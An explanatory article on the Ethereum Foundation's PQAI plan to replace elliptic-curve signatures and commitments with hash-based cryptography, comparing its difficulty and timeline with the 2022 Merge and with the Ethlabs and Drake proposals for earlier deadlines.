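# Ethereum's post-quantum, post-AI upgrade and why the Ethereum Foundation calls it harder than the 2022 Merge

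## How Ethereum uses elliptic curves, and what would replace them

On 23 November, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) published a plan to replace the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Ethereum, a public blockchain that records who owns the currency ether and runs programs that can hold and move it. The replacements would rely on hash functions, a simpler mathematical tool that Ethereum already uses for other purposes. The Foundation calls the project PQAI, for post-quantum, post-AI. It considers the project harder than the Merge, which changed how the network agrees on its records in September 2022, and believes there is less time to finish it.

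### Who runs Ethereum

Ethereum has run without downtime since 2015, according to *A more secure Ethereum*, a guide on the project's website. No company operates it. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the record and must agree on the order of transactions. Otherwise, someone could spend the same ether twice.

Before the Merge, Ethereum reached agreement through proof of work, in which computers competed to solve puzzles. It now uses proof of stake. Anyone can become a validator by depositing 32 ether, worth about $61,000 when Fortune's *Everything to know about the Ethereum merge* (2022) appeared. About every 12 seconds, the protocol picks a random validator to propose the next block of transactions, and other validators sign votes on whether the block is valid. A validator who signs contradictory votes loses part of the deposit.

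Ethereum runs on several programs, called clients, none of which is the single official one. Different teams write them from the same public rules, so that a bug in one need not stop the whole network. The software company Consensys maintains two clients, Teku and Besu, and is preparing both for post-quantum tests, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). Having several clients makes rule changes awkward, because they all have to switch to the new rules at the same moment, in a hard fork. A node that stays on the old rules drops out of the shared record.

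Developers had scheduled the trial of Glamsterdam, for example, the fork now in testing, for 26 October 2026 on Hoodi, a public test network. They postponed it after the security firm ChainSecurity found a few projects that the fork's new fee rules would leave vulnerable. After consultation, they decided on one of their regular calls to go ahead with the design unchanged. A fork needs an exact start time, and the Ethereum Foundation now lists the trial's as 15 December at 19:12:24 UTC.

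The Foundation takes part in those calls but does not control them. It is a non-profit that pays for much of the research and helps the teams coordinate. The Ethereum Foundation's *Post-Quantum Ethereum* states that the Foundation "is not Ethereum itself, nor a central authority within the network". Changes go through open meetings of developers from the client teams, and take effect only if the people who run nodes install the new software. PQAI is therefore a proposal, though it comes from the best-funded research group in the field.

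### Public and private keys

Ownership on Ethereum depends on digital signatures. Each ordinary account has a private key and a public key. The private key is a random number of up to 256 bits that only the owner should know, while anyone may see the public key. To send ether, the owner's wallet uses the private key and the transaction details to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature without learning anything useful about the private key.

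A wallet's public key is calculated from its private key using an elliptic curve. For Ethereum wallets, the curve is the set of solutions to y² = x³ + 7, where each side is replaced by its remainder after division by a very large prime. A fixed rule combines any two points on the curve into a third, called their sum. All wallets use the same public starting point, G. If a wallet's private key is the number k, its public key is kG, the sum of k copies of G.

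A wallet can compute kG from k quickly by repeated doubling. To reach 100G, it doubles G six times, passing through 2G, 4G, 8G, 16G and 32G to 64G, and then adds 64G, 32G and 4G. A 256-bit private key takes a few hundred such steps. Finding k from G and kG with the long-standing general methods takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, a 39-digit number, on an ordinary computer.

An account's security depends on that difference. Someone who could reverse the step would have the private key and could sign transactions that the network couldn't distinguish from the owner's. The Ethereum Foundation's post-quantum team expects that attackers could steal funds and impersonate users but not rewrite old history, so past transactions and finalized blocks would stay valid. Accounts that have only ever received ether have some extra protection, because an address is a hash of the public key, and the key itself stays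 hidden until the first outgoing transaction.

### Where the protocol depends on curves

Wallets sign with ECDSA, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, another guide on the project's website, lists this as one of Ethereum's four main uses of elliptic curves.

Validators need something different. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and nodes could not comfortably pass around and check every vote one at a time. Their BLS signatures solve this by addition. A validator with private key a turns the vote into a point M on a curve and signs by computing aM. If two more validators, with keys b and c, sign the same vote, then anyone can add the three signatures:

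aM + bM + cM = (a + b + c)M

The sum is still one point and takes up 96 bytes. A pairing, another operation on curves, lets a node check it against the sum of the three public keys, and the same check works equally well for thousands of validators. BLS signatures also feed the random draw that assigns validators their duties and picks who proposes a block, as Aryaethn (2026) notes in *Post-Quantum RANDAO*, a draft on how to replace that draw.

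Blobs are large packets of temporary data from rollups, networks that process transactions elsewhere and rely on Ethereum to secure the results. Ethereum uses KZG commitments so that a node can confirm a blob's data is available without downloading all of it. The software treats the data as a polynomial, a formula such as 3 + 5x + 2x², and computes from it a single point on an elliptic curve that serves as the blob's fingerprint. Anyone who receives a piece of the blob and a short proof can check the piece against the fingerprint.

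Applications on Ethereum also use their own curves, mostly in SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone has carried out a computation correctly. On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation warned that people should treat one popular curve, BN254, as insecure even against ordinary computers. They advised users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to withdraw their deposits calmly over the coming weeks. They said this does not put Ethereum's own protocol or ether in ordinary wallets at risk. Wallets, validators and blobs use other curves.

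Ethereum nodes also identify themselves to one another with keys on the same curve that wallets use, though lists of what needs replacing rarely include this. A contributor to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*, a thread on Ethereum's research forum, notes that those identities and the encrypted links between nodes would need to be replaced.

| Part of Ethereum | Present tool | What a forger could do | Replacement in development or under study |
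|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets | ECDSA | Spend the owner's funds | A new signature for each account, through account abstraction |
| Validators | BLS | Cast other validators' votes | Hash-based signatures, combined by a proof |
| Blobs | KZG | Vouch for altered data | Commitments built on hashes, or on lattices |
| Applications | Curve-based SNARKs | Pass off a false result as proven | STARKs, proofs built on hashes |

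Account abstraction lets each account set its own rule for what counts as a valid signature, so users can switch to post-quantum signatures one at a time. Validators have to switch together, because they must all be able to check one another's votes.

### Hash functions

A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short output of fixed length. Keccak-256, which Ethereum uses to derive addresses, always returns 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The output begins 1c8aff95 for the word "hello" and c5d24601 for an empty input. The same input always gives the same output, but nobody has a practical way to work back from an output to an input, or to find two inputs with the same output.

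Keccak scrambles 1,600 bits in memory through 24 rounds of simple operations that move bits around and combine them. The output has no visible relation to the input, which is Keccak's main difference from a curve. If you know aM and bM on a curve, you can compute (a + b)M, but you can't work out the hash of a sum from the hashes of the two numbers. The regularity of curves makes BLS signatures convenient, but it also gives attackers a structure to exploit. Drake thinks AI could expose weaknesses in such "algebraic systems" within months, without any quantum computer, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026).

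Nobody has proved that Keccak is safe. Confidence in a hash function comes from the number of specialists who have tried and failed to break it. On 24 November, the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256 over Poseidon (with its successor, Poseidon2), BLAKE3, BLAKE2 and SHA2-256, according to *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026). They wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide margin of safety. Clients already include Keccak-256 and SHA2-256, so this choice also avoids adding a third general-purpose hash.

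Choosing Keccak over BLAKE3 makes proving slower, which matters because the new design needs proofs about huge numbers of hashes. A machine with 16 virtual processors can prove roughly 2.2 million of BLAKE3's basic operations a second. For Keccak, the figure is a little over 500,000 in leanVM, the Foundation's own proving system, on its target hardware. The two operations differ in size, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the researchers evidently think the slower rate is enough. They rejected BLAKE3 because few people have tried to break it and because it scrambles its data for only seven rounds.

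Poseidon's designers built it from arithmetic on large numbers to reduce the computation that proofs require. As recently as April 2026, the Foundation listed a $1 million Poseidon Prize among its post-quantum work. The current preference for Keccak over Poseidon fits the wider distrust of algebra.

### What a quantum computer changes

A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a blend of many values at once. Reading the qubits gives only one value, so a quantum algorithm must first make the wrong answers cancel out.

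In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this for problems with a hidden repeating pattern. Elliptic curves have such a pattern because repeatedly adding G to itself eventually leads back to the starting point. A private key is in effect a position in that cycle. Shor's algorithm finds the pattern, and the work grows only modestly with key length, so bigger keys would not help for long. Cryptographers therefore describe elliptic curves as broken by quantum computers, not just weakened.

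No existing quantum computer can break the elliptic curves Ethereum uses. According to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, Google's researchers estimated in March 2026 that a curve of the size Ethereum's wallets use might be broken with roughly 1,200 logical qubits, well below earlier estimates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit made from many physical ones. Current machines have a few thousand error-prone physical qubits.

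Shor's algorithm doesn't work against hash functions because they lack the kind of pattern it exploits. The remaining quantum threat is Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, which speeds up plain guessing. An ordinary search through N possibilities takes about N tries, while Grover's takes about the square root of N. For a 256-bit hash, that cuts the work of finding an input from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which would still take about ten million trillion years at a trillion steps a second. Doubling the length of the output would restore the original margin.

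The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, takes a stricter view of 256-bit hashes and rules out SHA-256 after 2030, according to a contributor to *Tasklist for post-quantum ETH*. A longer hash would meet that requirement, which is much easier than replacing elliptic curves with a different kind of cryptography.

Post-quantum signatures can also be built on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain short paths are hard to find. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology finalized two post-quantum signature standards, one based on lattices and the other on a hash function. Lattice signatures tend to be smaller, but *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*, a proposal for how validators might register new keys, favors hashes. It argues that safe settings for lattice schemes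 are very hard to choose, and that their security proofs often use techniques whose validity against quantum computers is uncertain. The choice for wallets was more open in early 2026, when the Ethereum Foundation's team was still evaluating two lattice schemes and a hash-based one.

### Signing a single bit

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the simplest method for producing a signature with a function that only scrambles its input.

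Suppose Alice will answer one yes-or-no question tomorrow and wants everyone to be able to tell that the answer is hers. Today she picks two long random numbers, one for "no" and one for "yes", and keeps both secret. She hashes each number and publishes the two hashes under her name. The secret numbers are her private key and the hashes are her public key.

If she decides on "yes" tomorrow, she publishes that answer together with the secret number for "yes". Anyone can hash the number and check that it matches the hash she published for "yes" the day before. To forge a "no", someone would need a number that hashes to her other published value, which means reversing the hash function. The scheme uses no elliptic curves, and its security depends only on the hash function.

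Now suppose she uses the same key for a second question, and this time answers "no". Both secret numbers are then public, so anyone can sign either answer to any question in her name, and nobody can tell which answers came from her. She can therefore use each key safely for only one signature.

To sign a longer message the same way, Alice hashes it to 256 bits and uses one pair of secret numbers for each bit, revealing one number from every pair. If each number is 32 bytes, her public key takes 16,384 bytes and each signature takes 8,192, compared with 96 for a BLS signature. Reusing the key still makes forgery possible, though a little less abruptly than with a shorter message. After two signatures on unrelated messages, both secrets are public in about half the pairs, and after four, in about seven-eighths, so a forger can sign more and more messages using only published numbers.

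A validator votes every few minutes for years, so it needs a public key that works for more than one signature. Usually, its software prepares many one-time keys in advance, hashes them in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash serves as the public key for all of them, and the software must track which one-time keys it has used. The Foundation's version for validators, leanXMSS, brings a signature down to roughly 3,000 bytes. The harder problem is that these signatures can't simply be added together into one, as BLS signatures can, and Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators.

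## Why the Foundation calls the upgrade harder than the Merge

Combining validators' signatures is only part of the work. Danga reports that the Foundation has set an internal deadline of 2029 to make validators, user accounts and blob commitments resistant to quantum computers. Kev Wedderburn gave the Foundation's reasons on 23 November in *PQAI #0* (2026), where he judged the project harder than the Merge, with less time available. His claim about difficulty holds up fairly well, but whether there is less time depends heavily on when one starts counting.

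### The argument in PQAI #0

The Foundation had been planning for quantum computers for several years, but Wedderburn now ranks AI as the more urgent risk. He writes that AI models find bugs in working software faster than people can review them, including thousands in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Models have also begun to improve on algorithms that no one had bettered for decades, and the Foundation does not expect the mathematics behind cryptography to be an exception. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, lists the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the developments that worried researchers.

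The kernel bugs are weak evidence about elliptic curves, because finding thousands of coding mistakes doesn't make it any easier to derive a private key from a public one. The improved algorithms are more relevant, since an attack on a curve would itself be a new algorithm.

Still, Wedderburn's case doesn't depend on predicting a break. Ethereum would fail without secure hash functions whatever signatures it used, so moving from curves to hashes removes a mathematical assumption without adding a new one. If the curves stay sound for another fifty years, Ethereum will have spent a few years on engineering it didn't need, but if they fail before the replacement is ready, forgers could spend other people's ether and cast validators' votes. Because the replacement takes years to build, waiting for proof of danger would mean starting too late.

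That reasoning applies better to the mathematics than to the software. New signatures and proofs need a lot of new code, and the same AI models that find bugs in Linux will also find bugs in that code.

Basis Desk, drawing on the post, attributes the difficulty mostly to the range of systems the change affects. Developers will have to rework tools and contracts built around BLS signatures, along with multi-signature wallets and staking pools. Hash-based signatures are larger, so they must also check that people can still run validators at home on modest hardware. Other planned features will have to wait.

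Those are good reasons to think the project is large, but they don't by themselves show that it is larger than the Merge. In *Ethereum Foundation's PQ Team and the M Question*, a discussion on the forum of the blockchain infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, a participant who said they had been involved in the Merge had already called the post-quantum migration harder.

### How developers carried out the Merge

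Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, published a first sketch of a proof-of-stake system in January 2014, before the network existed. Danny Ryan joined the project in about 2017 and became one of the Foundation's main researchers on it. He told Future that the switch already felt like a foregone conclusion when he joined.

Developers first ran proof of stake on a separate network, the Beacon Chain, which they started on 1 December 2020. Validators deposited real ether, proposed blocks and voted on them, but the blocks contained no user transactions. Miners, who operated the puzzle-solving computers, kept running the main Ethereum network. For 21 months, a failure of the Beacon Chain could have cost validators money without affecting ordinary users' funds.

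Joining the two chains was simpler than earlier plans had suggested. Mikhail Kalinin, a Consensys researcher, recalled in an interview with the company that he had the idea of replacing the proof-of-work engine with the Beacon Chain and leaving everything else alone. His colleagues thought it reasonable, and the high-level design was fixed from then on. Working out the details took much longer. Every node would need two programs, an execution client to process transactions and a consensus client to follow the validators' votes. With four main execution clients and five consensus clients, the teams had twenty pairings to test.

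The developers began with small networks. AMBCrypto journalist Shraddha described an early round of work called Amphora, with milestones M1 to M4 that added complexity and a wider mix of nodes, and a shared devnet named Pithos. By spring 2022 the developers were also running the switch on copies of the live network. On 13 April, TIME's *Ethereum's 'Merge' Upgrade Will Be Later Than June* (2022) reported the delay, and some miners were betting on a further one.

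Fortune (2022) reported that testing was still turning up many problems in May. Tim Beiko, who ran the developers' calls for the Foundation, objected to the word "delay". He saw catching a client crash late in the process as part of keeping Ethereum safe. The developers then switched three public test networks: Ropsten in June, Sepolia in July and Goerli in August.

Developers also had to choose what would trigger the Merge. Earlier Ethereum hard forks had started at a block number agreed in advance. Developers instead set the Merge to start when the total difficulty of all mining since Ethereum began reached a chosen value, because a hostile minority of miners would find that much harder to manipulate, as Galaxy's *A Step-By-Step Overview of Ethereum’s Merge Upgrade and Associated Risks* explains. But nobody could predict exactly when the network would reach that value.

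The Merge took place at 06:42 UTC on 15 September 2022. Developers were watching for finality, the point at which so many validators have voted for a block that reversing it would cost them a large part of their deposits. They hoped to see two 6.4-minute periods become final with most validators taking part, according to a preview in Fortune (2022). Marius van der Wijden, one of the developers, warned that small bugs sometimes appear only after a couple of days, but the network kept running.

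People who only held ether did not have to do anything for the Merge. Their keys, addresses and balances carried over, and so did contracts. Node operators had to update their software, and anyone who had run only an execution client had to add a consensus client. Miners had to stop or mine another currency. Validators could not withdraw their ether until April 2023, because developers had left withdrawals out of the Merge to keep it small.

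### Comparing the two upgrades

| | The Merge | PQAI |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the protocol | How nodes agree on blocks | Validator signatures, account signatures and blob commitments |
| People who must act | Node operators, validators and miners | Node operators, validators and, in time, most account owners |
| Rehearsal | A parallel chain for 21 months, then complete trials on test networks | Test networks for the protocol, but no full trial of the move by wallets and contracts |
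| Outside software | Mining software and a few contracts | Wallets, staking pools, multi-signature wallets and contracts that check BLS |
| If it runs late | Mining continues | Ethereum goes on relying on elliptic curves |

The Merge did not change account signatures, and validators had used BLS signatures on the Beacon Chain for 21 months before payments depended on them. PQAI replaces both kinds of signature, along with the blob commitments.

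The validators' part of the upgrade leaves the least room for error. *EF Protocol* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation's September statement of priorities, explains that validators' signatures and the method of combining them can change only through a hard fork, whereas account abstraction will let accounts adopt new signature schemes without a fork for each one. The Foundation's protocol researchers therefore want a complete, well-tested design before they release any of it. Under their July roadmap, full protection would arrive five hard forks after Glamsterdam.

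The people who had to act at the Merge already ran Ethereum software, and most of them followed its announcements. Such people can update quickly, as they did in about a week for Muir Glacier, a small fork at the start of 2020. PQAI requires several updates from them, and validators must also register new keys. Account owners will be slower. Ethereum has hundreds of millions of accounts, and nobody can safely change an account's key without its owner. Some owners have lost their keys or died, and many more don't follow protocol news.

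Developers could rehearse the Merge almost completely, because a test network can contain every kind of participant and a copy of the live network also includes the real balances. Client teams can test PQAI's protocol changes the same way. They also plan a registry where validators can record their new keys one fork before the first post-quantum parts of the protocol depend on them, which is a modest version of what the Beacon Chain offered. But test networks can't show whether millions of people will update their wallets, or what will happen to contracts that nobody maintains.

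The two projects differ most in their effect on outside software. Most contract authors had nothing to fix at the Merge. Contracts that used mining difficulty for random numbers began receiving a value from the Beacon Chain instead, and blocks began arriving at regular 12-second intervals.

PQAI affects far more of them. A staking pool runs validators with deposits from many people, so its operators handle BLS keys, and its contracts may need to as well. A multi-signature wallet is a contract that releases funds only when enough of its owners approve, such as three out of five. It usually checks their ECDSA signatures in its own code, so giving each owner a safer personal account may not be enough. Other contracts check BLS signatures, which became much cheaper in May 2025 when a fork added built-in functions for checking them. Some contracts can't be changed by anyone. If such a contract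 accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, retiring the curve could lock up its funds, and keeping the curve leaves them exposed.

The Merge was harder in other ways. It replaced the network's method of agreement at a single moment that nobody could schedule precisely, while the network held other people's money, and there was no practical way back to mining. Developers can spread PQAI over several forks, and an owner who makes a mistake when moving to a new account loses only that account. The economics of proof of stake were also less familiar than the cryptography is now. Researchers had to find rewards and penalties that would keep hundreds of thousands of strangers honest, whereas hash-based signatures go back to Lamport's work in the 1970s.

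The Merge had determined opponents, too. Miners stood to lose their income, and Fortune described a vocal minority who thought it a colossal mistake. Some of them objected on principle that a few large companies already held much of the staked ether. After the switch, a group of miners kept a proof-of-work copy of Ethereum running under another name. PQAI doesn't abolish anyone's business, although developers may face a bitter argument over accounts whose owners never move.

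Part of the difficulty comes from the Foundation's choice to combine two projects. Its September plan replaces the signatures and, in the same series of forks, redesigns how blocks become final, with the aim of cutting the wait from minutes to seconds. The Foundation could try to replace the signatures and leave the rest of proof of stake mostly unchanged. The two projects share researchers and client developers, so a delay in one can easily hold up the other.

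The best evidence that PQAI is harder is that it affects wallets and outside contracts, which the Merge barely touched. The two upgrades are closer in difficulty for the core protocol, where the Merge was riskier on the day it went live but PQAI has more parts.

### How the Foundation reached this view

In *Ethereum's Ship of Theseus*, a post on BlockEden.xyz's blog, Noda (2026) counts eight years of post-quantum research up to March 2026, which puts the start in 2018. According to ForkLog's *Ethereum Foundation Establishes Post-Quantum Security Team*, Drake dates the start to 2019, when the subject came up in a talk titled "Eth3.0 Quantum Security" at the StarkWare Sessions conference. At the time, developers were still building what they called Eth2, the proof-of-stake system, so quantum security was at least one major version away.

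By Drake's account, post-quantum security became central in 2024 to "lean Ethereum", a broad plan to simplify and rebuild the protocol. He set out the plan under that name on the Foundation's blog in July 2025, with hash-based cryptography used throughout.

Besides fearing a break, Drake saw a competitive advantage in the upgrade. He told the podcast Bankless that post-quantum security was more an opportunity than a hurdle. He thought Ethereum would be the first global financial system to have such protection, ahead of Bitcoin and traditional finance, and that this would be a natural selling point. The Foundation's researchers had reasons to want much of this redesign well before AI made it look urgent. That doesn't make their warnings wrong, but it is a reason to examine the timetable separately from the design.

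In January 2026 the Foundation formed a dedicated post-quantum team under the cryptographic engineer Thomas Coratger. Drake said then that timelines were accelerating. On 25 March the Foundation opened a public website about the work, and by then more than ten client teams were running joint test networks every week, according to Noda. The Foundation did not believe that a quantum computer able to break Ethereum's cryptography was imminent, but it argued that moving a global network takes years of coordination, engineering and formal verification (using mathematical proof to check that software is correct).

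In its September statement, the Foundation turned this into a commitment to protect accounts, validators and blob data by December 2029, in line with the dates Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft had set for their own systems. About 60 researchers and engineers helped set the priorities. The Foundation said it would plan for a capable quantum computer as early as 2030, an assumption it called "deliberately aggressive". It acknowledged that most credible estimates were later, some much later, and that such a machine might never be built. It also moved post-quantum work to just below keeping the live network safe on its list of priorities. Earlier in the year, that work had been one of five long-term research areas in the lowest tier.

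The plan included a fallback in case time ran short. A reduced version, ready two forks before full protection, would keep Ethereum running if a quantum computer arrived, but with weaker guarantees that researchers have yet to define. The Merge was similarly carried out without withdrawals, but this fallback would leave out some of the security.

AI played no part in the September argument. By 23 November, shortly after Ethereum's developer conference in Mumbai, Wedderburn was calling AI the more urgent risk. The Foundation had based its internal deadline of 2029 on quantum computers, but it kept that date, subject to a review in January.

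### Whether there is less time

| Counting from | The Merge, to September 2022 | PQAI, to December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| First research | 8 years 8 months | About 11 to 12 years |
| First joint tests by client teams | 3 years | At least 3 years 9 months |
| First live network with real deposits | 21 months | Not started |
| Public commitment | 7 years, or 22 months | 3 years 3 months |

PQAI has more time than the Merge had, if both are counted from the first research. That comparison is a poor guide to the engineering, because post-quantum Ethereum was a side project for a few researchers for much of that period, as proof of stake was in its first years.

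The figures for public commitment vary the most, depending on which event counts as the commitment. In September 2015 developers added the "difficulty bomb", code that would gradually slow mining until people had a strong reason to leave it. If that counts as the promise to move to proof of stake, the Merge took seven years, and PQAI has less than half as long. A stricter reading starts in November 2020, when developers opened the validator deposit contract and people began locking up ether they couldn't withdraw until after the switch. On that count the Merge took 22 months. The Foundation made its dated post-quantum commitment in September 2026, which leaves 39 months.

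Joint testing is probably the fairest starting point, since it begins once separate teams have working software to connect. Teams building proof-of-stake clients first tested together in Ontario in September 2019. If the weekly networks Noda describes are the equivalent, PQAI has nine months more than the Merge took. However, Basis Desk describes the validator devnet under way in November as an initial one. Starting there leaves 37 months, almost exactly what the Merge needed from the same stage. Both counts give PQAI at least as much time as the Merge had, but PQAI has more work to do.

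The Foundation's claim is easier to defend if "less time" means less room for delay. Developers postponed the difficulty bomb six times as the Merge slipped. The delays were embarrassing and used more electricity, but mining kept the network secure in the meantime. The elliptic curves may not stay secure through a similar delay, because an attacker wouldn't wait for developers to finish the upgrade. The Foundation calculated in September that the five forks would have to follow one another every 7.2 months on average, and admitted that this left little room for error.

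AI makes the time available harder to estimate. The Foundation could compare its 2029 date with published forecasts of quantum hardware, but nobody can forecast a mathematical discovery in a comparable way. In the days after the warning about BN254, Buterin said the cryptography validators use was no longer "comfortably safe", as Halvorsen reported in *Buterin* (2026). Drake has already suggested finishing a year earlier, in December 2028. When the Foundation first scheduled its January review, in September, it wanted outside experts to reassess progress in quantum computing.

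## The case for finishing sooner and the case against hurrying

The Foundation's 2029 date had critics before Wedderburn's post appeared. On 11 November, twelve days earlier, a research group called Ethlabs proposed a plan, pqai27, that would put most of the essential protection in place by the end of 2027. Drake, at the Foundation itself, had suggested December 2028. Both accept the move away from elliptic curves, but they differ from the September plan over how much Ethereum should finish first and what it should give up to do so.

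### What Ethlabs wants by 2027

Ethlabs has set two targets, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), another machine-written summary. Ethereum would be "pqai-ready" once validators reach agreement without elliptic curves and every user account has an accessible way to switch. It would be "pqai-scaled" once it could also handle its full load of transactions. Ethlabs wants the first in 2027 and treats the second as a stretch goal.

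Some ether could still be at risk once Ethereum was ready in this sense, because an account counts as having a way to switch even if its owner never uses it. Wallet developers would still have to offer the new signatures clearly, and exchanges would have to recognise them, according to NewsBTC's *Ethlabs Calls for Ethereum Quantum Protection in 2027 as Upgrade Priorities Shift* (2026). The definition also leaves out blob commitments, so rollups might have to wait longer for protection or manage with less capacity.

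Developers have good reason to start with validators and accounts. Forgery there would do the most lasting damage because stolen money is hard to return, whereas developers can speed up a slow network later.

Ethlabs also wants more protection against ordinary software bugs. EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026) describes the group's concern that AI could speed up the search for weaknesses in cryptography and flaws in code. Ethlabs therefore recommends formal verification and keeping several independent clients.

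Some of its supporting evidence is weaker. Ethlabs noted that the US government had moved its quantum target from 2035 to 2030 and that Google was aiming for 2029. Those dates show that other organisations have become more worried, but they support the Foundation's schedule at least as well as a 2027 one. Halvorsen reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have since chosen the first half of 2027 for their own systems. But companies can order their staff to update their servers, and nobody has that authority over Ethereum.

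In EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026), Barnabé Monnot of Ethlabs described the plan as the group's own position and said developers had not agreed on it. Developers discussed its urgency on a call on 12 November, and Monnot called the threats growing but uncertain. Two weeks later, Consensys backed the smaller target and aimed to reach it in Hegotá, the fork after Glamsterdam. EconoTimes reported that Consensys's client teams will first test whether they can deliver the changes.

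### Quick Slots and FOCIL

Every feature in a fork takes time, because each client team has to build it and test it with the other teams. Ethlabs began by withdrawing Quick Slots, its proposal to shorten the 12 seconds between blocks in Hegotá, so that its researchers can work on pqai27. Monnot says they still intend to pursue faster blocks in 2028.

Users would therefore get quicker confirmations later, but developers would avoid making two difficult changes at once. Shorter gaps between blocks leave validators less time to share and combine signatures, and the hash-based signatures are about thirty times as large as the current ones.

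The argument over FOCIL, short for fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, is harder. Most validators propose blocks assembled by a few specialised builders, who pay them to do so and can leave out transactions they dislike. In late 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, most blocks for a time came through intermediaries that filtered out its transactions.

Under FOCIL, the protocol would pick 16 validators at random for each block. Each would publish a list of pending transactions it had seen, up to 8 kilobytes long. The builder would have to include every valid transaction on the lists unless the block was full, and other validators would refuse to vote for a block that broke the rule. One honest validator among the 16 could then be enough to get a transaction included.

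Ethlabs worries that FOCIL could delay the Hegotá fork, and recommends including it only if the 2027 target remains achievable. Leaving it out would also let execution client teams more quickly deliver Frames, a new kind of transaction that lets accounts choose their own signatures. Ethlabs is also unsure whether FOCIL would work with a proposed method of combining signatures, or with a post-quantum version of Gasper, Ethereum's current system for agreeing on blocks.

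The size of new signatures alone could cause trouble. An 8-kilobyte list holds about 70 simple transfers today, but it would hold only two if account signatures grew to 3,000 bytes, as validators' signatures will. Developers could raise the limit or find a way to compress the lists, but they would have to design and test that change too.

Monnot helped write the original FOCIL proposal, so this campaign has support from people who care about censorship. There is a serious case for keeping FOCIL in the fork, though none of the three outlets that covered pqai27 quotes a developer defending its inclusion. Owners can't move to safer keys unless a builder includes their transactions. The Tornado Cash users whom the Foundation told to withdraw in December have the same problem.

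Still, a censored transaction usually gets through once a less selective builder wins a block, whereas a thief with a forged signature can take the money permanently. That favours postponing FOCIL if the delay saves several months. If it saves only a few weeks, Ethereum would be giving up a useful protection for very little. The public accounts of the proposal don't estimate the time saved, so it is hard to know whether Ethlabs is right.

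### Drake's target of December 2028

Drake expects AI-assisted attacks that need only ordinary computers to become a risk in 2027 or 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026). His date of December 2028 falls at the end of that period, so it makes more sense as an estimate of how soon developers could finish than as a date by which Ethereum would certainly be safe.

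His case for haste depends partly on how people would learn of an attack. Researchers might announce that an attack was possible while keeping the method secret. EconoTimes reported on 2 December that Drake estimates AI models anyone can download are about nine months behind unreleased ones. Blockchains might then have roughly nine months before the method became widely available.

The September plan allows an average of 7.2 months for each fork, so developers who waited for an announcement might complete only one in nine months. Even nine months may be optimistic, because a rival laboratory or a government could look for the same method as soon as it knew one existed.

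Something close to such an announcement may already have happened. On 2 December, three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but didn't name the algorithms. If the findings affect Ethereum's curves, the nine months would run from that date to early September 2027, and even Ethlabs might not have finished by then.

Despite that arithmetic, Drake argues that Ethereum could be among the first systems to complete the change because its blockchain is transparent and has few layers to upgrade. That may be true of the core protocol, but the change also involves wallets, exchanges and old contracts.

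The Foundation's target date has moved closer to his. By 1 December he was describing it as mid-2028, possibly sooner, and said the Foundation had given a team access to undisclosed AI models to study attacks on elliptic curves. A week later, *Is Ethereum Quantum Resistant?* (Daodu, 2026) gave the Foundation's target as the end of 2027, calling it a goal rather than a deadline. That date may refer to a smaller first stage like the one Ethlabs wants. These dates are hard to reconcile with the internal 2029 deadline, and the January review would be a good time to settle on a single date.

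| Plan | Date | What would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Ethlabs' pqai-ready | 2027 | Validator signatures, and a way for every account to switch |
| Foundation's reduced version | About October 2028, at the planned pace | Enough to keep Ethereum running, with weaker guarantees |
| Drake's earlier target | December 2028 | The post-quantum upgrade |
| Foundation's September plan | December 2029 | Protection for accounts, validators and blob data |

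The October 2028 date comes from counting back two forks, or a little over 14 months, from December 2029. Ethlabs' target is about ten months before October 2028, a much smaller gap than the two years between the headline dates. The comparison is approximate because Ethlabs would accept lower capacity at first, while the Foundation's fallback would have weaker security.

All these dates are goals. As NewsBTC observes of pqai27, a research group's preferred date doesn't set when the network activates anything, and neither does the Foundation's internal deadline. PQAI also has no equivalent of the difficulty bomb to pressure developers, so client teams can miss the date without immediately affecting users.

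### The danger of new cryptography

One of the best arguments against rushing comes from the Foundation's own post-quantum team, which warns that deploying immature cryptography too quickly can create more risk than it removes.

That concern has good precedents. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology kept SIKE, a post-quantum encryption scheme, in its competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE used elliptic curves in a new way that was meant to resist quantum computers, but it was weaker than the older cryptography it might have replaced.

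PQAI's signatures are much less likely to fail that way, because they depend on a hash function that specialists have studied for years. The software that will combine them is less familiar. Someone must use a new proving system to produce a SNARK showing that thousands of separate signatures are valid, rather than adding the signatures together. A serious bug there could make nodes accept votes that validators never cast.

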